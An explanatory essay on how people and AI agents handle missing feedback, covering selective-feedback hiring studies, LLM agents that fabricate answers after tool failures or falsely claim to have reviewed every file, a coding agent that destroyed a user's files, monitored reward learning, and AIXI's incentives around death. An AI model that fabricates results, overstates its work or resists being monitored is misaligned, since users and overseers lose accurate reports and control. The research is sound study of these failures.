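A person who rejects a job applicant rarely finds out how well the applicant would have done. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) examined what people learn from such selective feedback. *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes the design. Sixty-four people used four clues of differing importance, such as the number of staff, to decide which companies would make a profit. Half the companies were profitable. One group of 32 made 120 decisions and learned the outcome after each. The other 32 made 240 decisions and learned the outcome only for companies they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

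In the final test, people with full feedback selected 52 per cent of the companies, and people with selective feedback selected 33 per cent. The selective-feedback group had apparently stored each rejected company as unprofitable, as if they had seen it fail. A model that filled in missing outcomes this way predicted a selection rate of 34 per cent. Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback did not impair performance, but the selective-feedback group had also made twice as many training decisions. People can probably learn from selective feedback which companies are better than others while still using too strict a threshold for selecting them.

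Imputing missing outcomes can be more accurate than ignoring them. Suppose someone judges 100 companies. They select 40, of which 30 make a profit, and reject 60, of which 20 would have. If they remember only the outcomes they saw, they will think that 75 per cent of companies are profitable. If they store every rejection as a failure, they will think that 30 per cent are. The true figure is 50 per cent, so the second estimate is slightly closer. If only 3 of the 60 rejected companies would have made a profit, the true figure would be 33 per cent, and the second estimate would be only 3 percentage points too low.

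So imputation should do least harm when most of the rejected cases are bad. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, varied the share of good cases and found this pattern. When 50 or 80 per cent of the cases were good, people with selective feedback accepted fewer than people with full feedback. When only 20 per cent were good, both groups eventually accepted about the same number, though the group with selective feedback took longer to reach that level. People with full feedback performed best overall, but the difference was small after 300 decisions. Stewart and colleagues regard their results as only partial support for the idea that people store the outcomes they expected.

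Ghaffarzadegan simulated how the error can grow. The simulated person gives each case a score, accepts it if the score is above a threshold, and moves the threshold towards the score after each mistake. With full feedback, wrongly accepted cases push the threshold up and wrongly rejected cases push it down, so it settles near the best value. If the person assumes that every rejection was correct, nothing pushes it down. The threshold rises until the person accepts so few bad cases that they stop noticing mistakes, and they will think their judgement has improved.

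The simulation could reproduce the selection rate in Elwin and colleagues' experiment with many combinations of skill and learning speed, so it can't show exactly how people fill in missing feedback. In all of these combinations, however, people underestimated how many good cases they had rejected.

This is close to the imitator's mistake, since in both cases the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. But a person rejects a company for a reason, whereas the robot picked its direction at random. A rejection would be useful evidence to an onlooker who hadn't seen the clues, but the person who made the decision has already used them. If they store the company as a failure, they treat a probable failure as certain. They could avoid this by storing a probability instead. If a third of rejected companies are profitable, as in the example, each rejection should count as a third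 of a success. But someone who starts with the wrong probability will keep storing it, because they never see an outcome that could correct it.

A wrong belief can also survive without imputation, because people avoid what they think is bad. *The road not taken* describes earlier research in which consistently choosing the option that seemed best produced biased evidence that could sustain a false impression. Imputation can make the belief more extreme. Suppose a robot starts with no opinion about a type of valve (one imaginary success and one imaginary failure), tries it twice and fails both times. It now estimates a 25 per cent chance of success, and two successes would bring the estimate back to 50 per cent. If it instead avoids such valves 20 times and records each avoidance as a failure, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent, and it would take 22 successes to return to 50 per cent.

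A person's goal can determine whether they correct a false belief. In two experiments in *Living and Learning* (2012), participants started with false beliefs about which applicants would be suitable, then chose whom to hire. They hired more applicants and corrected these beliefs when their task was to learn, but hired few and kept the beliefs when it was to perform well. They also counted rejected applicants as unsuitable, so those who hired fewer came to believe that good applicants were rarer. An agent that has to perform well can still accept a few cases at random from those it would normally reject. In the company example, accepting 12 of the 60 rejected companies would reveal about 4 profitable ones. Multiplying by 5 suggests 20 among all 60, and adding the 30 already found gives the true total of 50.

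## How do language-model agents handle missing results?

In July 2025 a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The agent is a language model that issues commands to the user's computer and reads the results. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, the agent proceeded as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. Slashdot quotes the agent's later guess that the command had probably failed silently.

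The loss is consistent with how move commands often work. If a folder called "project" exists, moving a file to "project" puts the file inside it. If no such folder exists, the same command can rename the file to "project". Each later move then replaces the previous file, so only the last one is left.

The agent expected its command to create a folder and relied on that expectation instead of checking. If it had listed the parent folder before the first move, it would have found no new folder. A listing after the first move would have shown a file where the folder should have been, and no file's contents would have been lost yet. The expectation was reasonable, because creating a folder nearly always works, but the agent ignored how much could be lost if it was wrong. Suppose folder creation fails once in 1,000 attempts and losing the files would mean losing 100 hours of work. Skipping the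 check then leads to an average loss of six minutes of work, while the check takes about a second.

### Partial data and outright denial

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools to find out how often agents make such mistakes. They gave four agents 30 tasks, each requiring a minimum of two to seven tool calls, such as reading a file, querying a database or requesting a web page. In each run, they set a program to break one chosen call in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a timeout, had an even chance of clearing on a retry and others never cleared, but every task had another route to the answer. They compared each final answer with the true one, counting it as a fabrication if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

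| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered in 19 to 68 per cent of cases and fabricated in 6 to 26 per cent. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, which suggests that skill alone doesn't prevent fabrication, though none of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026.

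How often agents fabricated also depended on the kind of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38.3 per cent of runs. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true total was 48,750. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3 per cent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 per cent. Kaynar and colleagues then broke the same call in the same task and varied only the result it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs with partial data, 19.8 per cent with a valid but empty result and 16.0 per cent with a denial. This is good evidence that the content of the result matters, although the kind of fault accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in fabrication across the main runs, and the choice of model for about 4 per cent.

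Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid on arrival and builds an answer on it. As evidence, they report that agents fabricated in 20.7 per cent of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0 per cent when they retried it three times or more. But partial data never look like a failed call, so all the runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group. When the tool denied access, the fabrication rate was similar however often the agent retried. The experiment therefore doesn't show that retrying makes an agent less likely to fabricate.

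Adding a monitor to check the agent's answers raised correct recovery from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. The monitor combined a stronger language model with ordinary code, which looked for the answer's main figures in the tools' output and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. An earlier version of the monitor only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

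With partial data, the monitor cut fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. If the agent receives half the rows and adds them correctly, the sum passes both checks. Detecting that rows are missing would require evidence from outside the faulty result, such as a separate count of the rows in the table, just as the valve robot needs a second sensor on a separate power supply.

Most language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, while correct answers stayed at about 45.5 per cent. The reasoning therefore led agents to fail honestly in some cases where they would otherwise have fabricated, perhaps because it helped them detect incomplete results. An instruction never to fabricate also helped when the tool returned an explicit error. With partial data it made no real difference (38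 per cent without it and 40 per cent with it), presumably because an agent can't apply the instruction to a gap it hasn't detected.

### When the tool reports success

The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study could look for another way to find the answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, removed that option to isolate what a model says after a failure. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, each asking for an exact value, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, and every call returned the same unusable result, so the only honest reply was that the lookup had failed. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it refused for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy. Their main analysis uses the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer.

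They asked the same questions under several prompts. With no instruction about tool output, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 10.2 per cent of replies. With an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, the rate rose to 14.1 per cent. Under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a software framework for building agents, it was 24.7 per cent, though that test used a slightly different procedure. Adding the instruction to use the returned value raised outright fabrication by 5.5 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.2 in gpt-oss-120b, 15.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The smaller models also fabricated more overall.

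What the tool returned mattered much more than the prompt. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the instruction.

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A "[REDACTED]" label in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| A record without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
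| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A record cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0% |

A partial result is probably most dangerous when what remains looks like an answer. This may explain why the rate was low for cut-off records even though Kaynar and colleagues found partial data to be the most dangerous. Sethi and colleagues cut the record off before the value, so there was nothing to report, whereas an agent can still compute a total from half a sales table.

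The zero in the last row also needs care, because Kaynar and colleagues' agents still fabricated in 6 to 15 per cent of runs after timeouts, denials and other explicit errors. Their tasks were longer and offered other routes to the answer, so an agent could recognise the fault and then make a mistake while working around it. A clear error message prevents the simplest kind of fabrication, but not every wrong answer that follows a failure.

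Sethi and colleagues audited nine agent frameworks and found that none of their standard prompts specified what the model should do when a tool fails. When they added an instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, dishonest replies fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. Telling the model to verify the result, without naming an alternative to answering, reduced them only to 6.5 per cent. They conclude that the model needs to be allowed a state other than having an answer. The FAILED status corresponds to ⊥ in the notation used for the valve robot.

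The added text may have worked partly for reasons other than naming the state. It also lists the results that count as failures, including redacted labels, empty results and unreadable text, which closely match the faults in the test, and it makes the model judge the result before starting on an answer. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, and the test can't show how often the added text would make an agent reject good data.

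The instruction carried over to other prompts. In CrewAI's prompt, it cut dishonest replies from 28.3 to 6.1 per cent on the eight subject areas the researchers had held back. The line is also useful to other software, because when the model wrote FAILED, its reply was honest more than 99 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the replies without the line contained fabrications.

### Claiming work that never happened

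Agents also misreport their own actions when every tool works. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, in which agents review a set of files and researchers compare each final report with the transcript of the agent's tool calls. The five tasks include a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Even so, the 12 models left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs.

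The table shows what five of the models, and all 12 together, reported after incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
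| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

(The first column of figures is a share of all runs, and the others are shares of the incomplete ones.)

These reports could leave users unaware of missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

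Inferring an unseen outcome is different from claiming an action that was never taken. When the valve robot turns the valve and gets no reading, it still has an efference copy of the command it sent, so "the valve is probably open" is a sound estimate with a known chance of error. "I read every file" is a claim about the agent's own commands. The model's context already records those commands, so a forward model has nothing to fill in. An agent that says this without having read every file is like a robot that reports turning a valve it never touched. Even patients with anosognosia who say they are raising a paralysed arm have apparently planned the movement.

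Delegation makes this distinction less clear. Some agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of a model, and the main agent may then have to infer from their reports what they read. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues found that requiring delegation made agents more likely to cover every file. But 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

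The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent. Milder cases are presumably more common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) analysed real sessions in which the agent later admitted that its report was wrong. Overstated success was the most common problem, and users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a false report.

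### Why agents fill the gap

One possible explanation is that agents have a strong prior about what tools return. Suppose one database query in 200 loses some rows, and the result looks normal either way. An agent that accepts every normal-looking result will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. It will do badly in an experiment that breaks a tool in nearly every run, but its prior may suit ordinary work. This could explain why agents accept half a table and why an error message makes them more honest. It explains the redacted values poorly, because "[REDACTED]" is not a plausible bank balance under any sensible prior, yet it produced the highest rate of dishonest replies. A prior about tools also can't explain a false claim to have opened a file.

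Training that rewards complete answers could explain more of these cases. If a grader sees only the final report, a false claim of success can receive as much reward as real success, and more than an honest admission of failure. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of o3, an earlier model that made false claims about its actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful, and it later rewarded honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Either the change didn't carry over to long file reviews or other parts of training still favoured a confident report.

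The status line removed most of the dishonest replies without further training, which also fits this explanation. The model could evidently recognise most of the unusable results and had been answering anyway. But when the agents received only half a sales table, they seem not to have noticed the problem, and rewarding honest reports would not be enough to correct that.

But nobody has yet shown that training causes overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation but did not test it. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. The models could then have learned to report completion regardless of what they did, and their reports would become false only when the work became tedious. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks. Graders would read only the final report for one copy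 and would also check the transcript for the other.

### Giving the agent an explicit belief state

A third explanation is that language-model agents have no explicit belief state. They choose each action from a growing log of text, which need not record the probability that, for example, a folder exists. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose using a separate program to update the probability of each hidden state by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The language model sees only these probabilities and a fixed description of the task, not the history.

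They tested the engine with GPT-4o, a much older model than those in OverclaimBench, on a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and indicates the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After one sound, opening the other door loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). After two sounds from the same side, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97 and opening the other door gains about 6.7 points on average, so listening again is better than opening a door after one sound.

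An agent that saw only the latest sound always opened a door immediately, and it chose correctly in 32 of 40 games. A second agent, which kept a description of its beliefs in ordinary language, did exactly the same. The agent with the engine listened an average of 1.45 times before choosing and was right in 38 of 40.

This evidence is weaker than the gap between 80 and 95 per cent suggests. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same engine in a separate batch, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games, or 84 per cent. The agent with written beliefs may also have been a poor comparison, because it may never have tracked its beliefs in a usable form. Its measured belief was an even split throughout, which is also what the scoring program entered whenever it could not extract probabilities from the text.

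One variant comes closer to the problem of missing feedback. The researchers stopped the engine from using any observations, so the belief stayed at 50 per cent for each door. The agent kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games. This was better than guessing, because opening a door at even odds would have lost 45 points on average. GPT-4o usually didn't guess when it could see that the odds were even, but a useful agent would also have reported that listening wasn't working.

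On a larger task, attacking a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the engine brought no clear gain. The agent with written beliefs had the highest average score, but the uncertainty ranges of all three agents overlapped heavily. Chattopadhayay and Halder compared the engine with only two of the six alternatives that the paper's abstract says it outperformed in both tasks. They also ran only three of the ten tests of the design that the abstract reports, and did not run the replication it reports on an open model.

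The engine also needs a table, supplied in advance, of how each action changes the world and how often each observation is wrong. A coding agent has no such table for a user's computer, and Wendland and colleagues' work on missingness suggests that it could not always learn one from its logs. Some of the failures in this area could be prevented with much simpler methods. Gemini CLI could have marked the folder as unconfirmed until a listing showed it. For a file review, the software that runs the agent could keep a list of the files the agent opened and attach it to the report.

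## What value should an agent give to a reward it cannot see?

An agent that knows what it did, and has a good estimate of what happened, may still not know how well it did. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from its reward, a number it receives after each action. Most methods assume that the agent always receives this number. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) drops that assumption. Its example is a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. The robot receives a negative reward if it spills water while the owner is at home, but no feedback if the owner is out. The spill is equally unwelcome in both cases, so the robot should avoid it even when the owner is out.

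### Separating the reward from the feedback

A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) describes this situation with two linked processes, the environment and the monitor. The environment covers the room, the chores and the reward rₑ that each action earns. The monitor determines what the agent learns about that reward. It has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and its own actions, such as calling the owner. It also has its own reward rₘ, such as a small penalty for the interruption. After each step the agent observes rₘ and a proxy reward

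r̂ = M(rₑ, sₘ, aₘ)

where sₘ and aₘ are the monitor's state and action. M may involve chance, and it returns either a number or ⊥. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum, over all steps t, of

γ^t (rₑ + rₘ)

where γ again discounts later rewards. The sum contains the true reward rₑ, which the agent may not see, and not the proxy r̂.

The agent's actions in the environment can change the monitor's state, but the monitor doesn't affect rₑ. An agent that models the environment and the monitor separately can work out that waiting for the owner to leave doesn't make a spill harmless. It can also take the monitor into account when planning, for example by trying unfamiliar actions while the owner is at home and acting cautiously at other times.

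Parisi and colleagues argue against treating the missing feedback as merely late, because it may never arrive. The water may dry before the owner comes home, or the robot may spill water only where the owner never looks. The robot would then receive no penalty and would interpret the owner's silence as indifference.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

When a learning program receives ⊥ instead of a reward, the simplest choice is to record it as 0. Suppose a good action earns 1, a bad one loses 1, and the agent can give up 0.2 to see its reward.

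| Action | True total | Total if the program reads ⊥ as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, watched | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Good, unwatched | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, watched | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Bad, unwatched | −1 | 0 |

This agent will give up reward to be watched, even though the best choice is to do the good action and keep that reward. When nobody is watching, it has no preference between the good action and the bad one. Its behavior also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale, which is arbitrary. If the designer subtracts 1 from every environment reward, the good action earns 0 and the bad one −2. The agent then prefers not to be watched whatever it does, which can give it a reason to interfere with its sensors.

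*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested this shortcut on a simulated robot that tends eight plants in a 10-by-10 grid. Watering a dry plant earned 1, watering a wet one lost 1, and watering the bare floor lost 0.2. At every step the robot could give up 0.2 to see its reward. When the program read ⊥ as 0, the robot learned to do this at every step. When the program discarded all steps without a visible reward, the robot learned to do it whenever it watered something.

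A third version replaced ⊥ with an estimate from a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward for each action. This robot soon stopped paying and came close to the best possible score. The estimates are a form of imputation, but the program trained the reward model only on rewards the robot had seen, so the model's own estimates were never used to train it.

The table explains why the first robot paid while watering, but not why it also paid while walking, when there was no reward to reveal and not paying would have saved 0.2. The robot apparently failed to find the best policy even for the distorted task.

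### The button and the coins

A reward model needs some observed rewards to learn from, and an agent may never observe any. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate this with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end, one step from where the agent starts, and a large coin lies at the far right. The agent earns a reward whenever it collects a coin, but it sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button that turns on monitoring, and pushing the button reduces its total reward. The agent has to push the button at least once to learn what the coins are worth, but after that the best policy is to walk right without pushing it.

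Many exploration methods rely on optimism. The agent starts with a high estimate for everything it hasn't tried, chooses the option with the highest estimate, and lowers that estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1, the large coin is worth 1 and is five steps away, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the agent initially values both coins at 1, the small coin looks worth 1 and the large one 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so the agent goes left.

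If the agent can see the reward, its estimate for the small coin falls to 0.1 and it goes right the next time. With monitoring off, it receives ⊥, so the estimate stays at 1 and it goes left every time. It never pushes the button, because it already expects the highest possible reward from the coin and the button only adds a penalty.

Posterior sampling, in which the agent picks one plausible version of the world at random and acts as if it were true, also fails. In every plausible version, an agent that already knew the coins' values would have no use for the button, so the sampling agent has no reason to press it. Adding informative rewards along the way doesn't help either. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor where every step carries a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties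 sooner. An agent could in principle calculate what the button's information is worth, as the valve robot did when deciding whether to run a check, but this calculation can be intractable even in small problems.

### Exploring by where one has been

Parisi and colleagues instead let the agent explore without consulting its reward estimates. At each step, their method finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often. If the agent has tried it N times in t steps, the method computes

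β = log t / N

When β is above a fixed threshold, the agent sets out to try that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, an agent that has taken a million steps needs to have tried each combination only 14 times. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring shrinks towards zero, but the agent never stops exploring completely.

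To reach its target, the agent learns a successor function, which predicts how soon and how often each action will lead there. It learns this function the way it learns ordinary values, but with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. The agent can always observe this artificial reward, because it depends only on the agent's state and action. The agent can therefore learn how to reach the target even while every real reward is missing.

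Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combination of state and action from every other. Each environment reward must be visible in at least some circumstances. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it returns either the true reward or ⊥. The proof therefore does not cover forged feedback.

They tested the method in small simulated worlds with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. The obstacles included quicksand, toxic clouds and a river current. One monitor hid each positive or negative reward half the time at random. In the other four, the agent had to pay 0.2 a time for feedback and obtain it in a particular way:

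- by asking for it
- by pushing a button
- by asking whichever of several experts was available
- by performing a sequence of actions in the right order

Across 100 runs of each combination, only directed exploration, of the six methods, found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every setting. Simple optimism worked perfectly when rewards were always visible and the world was predictable, but hiding rewards at random half the time was enough to make it settle on worse policies.

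The method's main practical weakness is that, to be thorough, it repeatedly tries every action, even harmful ones, in every state. A simulated agent can walk into a toxic cloud 14 times, but a household robot can't repeat a comparably harmful action that often. The method also keeps a separate count for each combination of state and action, so it suits only worlds with a fairly small number of states.

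### Rewards that never become visible

Some rewards may stay hidden no matter how long the agent explores. The environment still produces those rewards, so a best policy exists, but the agent may be unable to identify it. Researchers classify these problems by comparing all the reward functions that agree on every reward the agent could ever see.

| Type of problem | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
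| Solvable | At least one policy is best under all these reward functions | The flow sensor sometimes fails |
| Unsolvable | No policy is best under all of them | One room has no sensor, and opening its valve could help or do damage |
| Hopeless | Every policy is best under at least one of them | No room has a sensor |

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in unsolvable problems the agent should give every reward it can never see the lowest possible value and find the best policy on that assumption. The paper calls this policy minimax-optimal. In its example, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never learns which. It should choose the gold, even if the treasure is there. In a hopeless problem,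 the rule can't guide the agent's choices in the task because every action has the same worst case, so the agent can only minimise the penalty for monitoring.

An agent that assumes the worst too early will never discover which rewards it could have seen. The method of Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternates between two kinds of episode, using learned forward models of both the environment and the monitor. In "optimize" episodes, it is optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times and pessimistic about those it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and tries to reveal rewards it has never seen. After n unsuccessful attempts to see a reward, it takes the chance of seeing it on the next attempt to be at most

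1 − e^(−β/n)

where a larger β makes the agent more persistent. With β = 3, this upper limit is 26 per cent after 10 attempts and 3 per cent after 100. Observe episodes become rarer as training goes on.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent will act almost as well as the minimax-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. Their bound on that number is the first of its kind for Mon-MDPs, and it is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance drops from 100 to 5 per cent, the bound becomes 20 times as large. They also show, in a simpler setting, that essentially no method can avoid this dependence.

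One of their test worlds contained a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several squares also worth −10 whose reward the agent never saw. The agent using the new method learned to avoid those squares, even when the monitor showed other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The agent using the 2024 method kept stepping onto them, because it started with random estimates of their value and never received the feedback to correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the older method would also learn to avoid the squares if its estimates started at the lowest value, so part of the difference comes from the starting values. The new method did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other 5, though the researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment. When they gave it a description of the 5 per cent monitor in advance, it needed about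 30 per cent fewer steps to find the minimax-optimal policy.

This kind of pessimism can make an agent useless. A household robot that assumes the lowest possible reward wherever it has no feedback will avoid every room without a sensor, even if the plants there need water. The designer also has to specify that lowest reward, and if they set it much too low, the robot will give up a lot of reward to avoid small uncertainties.

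### Guessing from similar cases

When nobody is watching people water a plant, they usually assume it is like other plants rather than assuming the worst. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested whether a reward model would generalize in the same way. They monitored only the left half of the simulated room and trained the model on rewards from that half. The robot watered plants properly on both sides, and the model's average squared error on the right was 1.004 times its error on the left.

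Strictly, this problem is unsolvable, since watering plants on the right could have been harmful and the robot would have received the same feedback. The robot succeeded because its neural network treated similar-looking plants alike, which was correct in this case. The researchers then added cacti, which looked different from the plants and gave a reward of -1 when watered, but placed them only on the unmonitored right side. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants. The model's error was now more than two billion times as large on the unmonitored side as on the monitored side, mainly because its error on the monitored side was almost zero. That accuracy on visible rewards was no evidence that the model could predict the reward for watering cacti.

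A more cautious agent can train many reward models and act on the less favourable predictions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models for a robot that watered plants in a room. The robot could see the results of watering plants and cacti on the left, but there were also unfamiliar plants on the right. At each planning stage, the program drew 10 models and improved the policy against either the worst 5 or the single worst. With the ordinary reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about 4 times per episode. The cautious policies watered that type about 80 per cent less often and the familiar plants more often.

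Unlike the worst-case rule, this approach lets the robot work without feedback in situations that resemble its training. But the experiment measured how often the robot watered unfamiliar plants, not whether watering them was a mistake. The average of 4 was also very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 8). Like a set of forward models, the method does not protect against a mistake that all the reward models share.

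### When every observation may stop

In a Mon-MDP, the agent keeps acting after it receives ⊥, but a robot that loses power takes no further actions and receives no further rewards or observations. To decide whether to risk losing power, the robot needs to assign a value to a future it will not observe.

Theorists have studied this problem using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove, with few assumptions about the environment, what an extremely capable reward-maximiser would do.

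Some programs that AIXI considers never produce the next observation, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Their share of the probability therefore goes to no observation. After turning a valve, for example, AIXI might assign a probability of 0.5 to seeing flow and 0.2 to seeing none, with the remaining 0.3 missing. A predictor whose probabilities can sum to less than one is called a semimeasure, and the missing part is its semimeasure loss. This loss is different from the probability of ⊥, which would be one of the listed observations.

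Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it would make no more observations and take no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is 0 at every step. To find an action's expected value, the agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds the results. The missing probability adds nothing to this sum, just as a reward of 0 would.

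Suppose AIXI can choose between a safe action and a risky one, and the value of each is a weighted average of future rewards between 0 and 1. The safe action has a value of 0.6 and no missing probability. The risky action has a 0.7 chance of leading to an average reward of 0.8, and the remaining 0.3 of the probability is missing. AIXI counts the missing part as zero reward, so the risky action's value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56, and AIXI chooses the safe action.

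Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the agent's choice, which would not happen in an ordinary decision problem where the probabilities sum to 1. The safe action is now worth −0.4 and the risky one 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.14, so the agent chooses the risky action, because the value of dying stayed at 0 while every other outcome became worse. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

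They tentatively suggest that designers might use a negative reward range as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous. Their proposal relies on the agent finding a harmless way to end its existence, which the reward range does not ensure.

Long survival also distorts the agent's estimate of the danger. Suppose AIXI gives equal probability to a safe world and to one that is identical except that it kills the agent with probability 0.3 at each step. After surviving 10 steps, AIXI gives the dangerous world odds of 0.7^10 to 1, a probability of about 3 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, tends to zero however dangerous the world is. Only its death could correct this estimate, and it can't observe that. If it always avoids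 a cliff, however, it can go on believing that jumping would be fatal.

### Reading the gap as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. It may reflect a defect in the predictor, because some of the programs it consults have stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the programs tend to stop when the agent is in danger.

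Wyeth and Hutter interpret the missing 0.3 as total ignorance about what comes next, so the agent considers every way of distributing it among possible futures. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the risky action could be worth anything from 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86. They choose a single value with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't sum to one. It starts from the lowest possible reward and adds each increment above it, weighted by the guaranteed probability of reaching that level under the agent's predictions.

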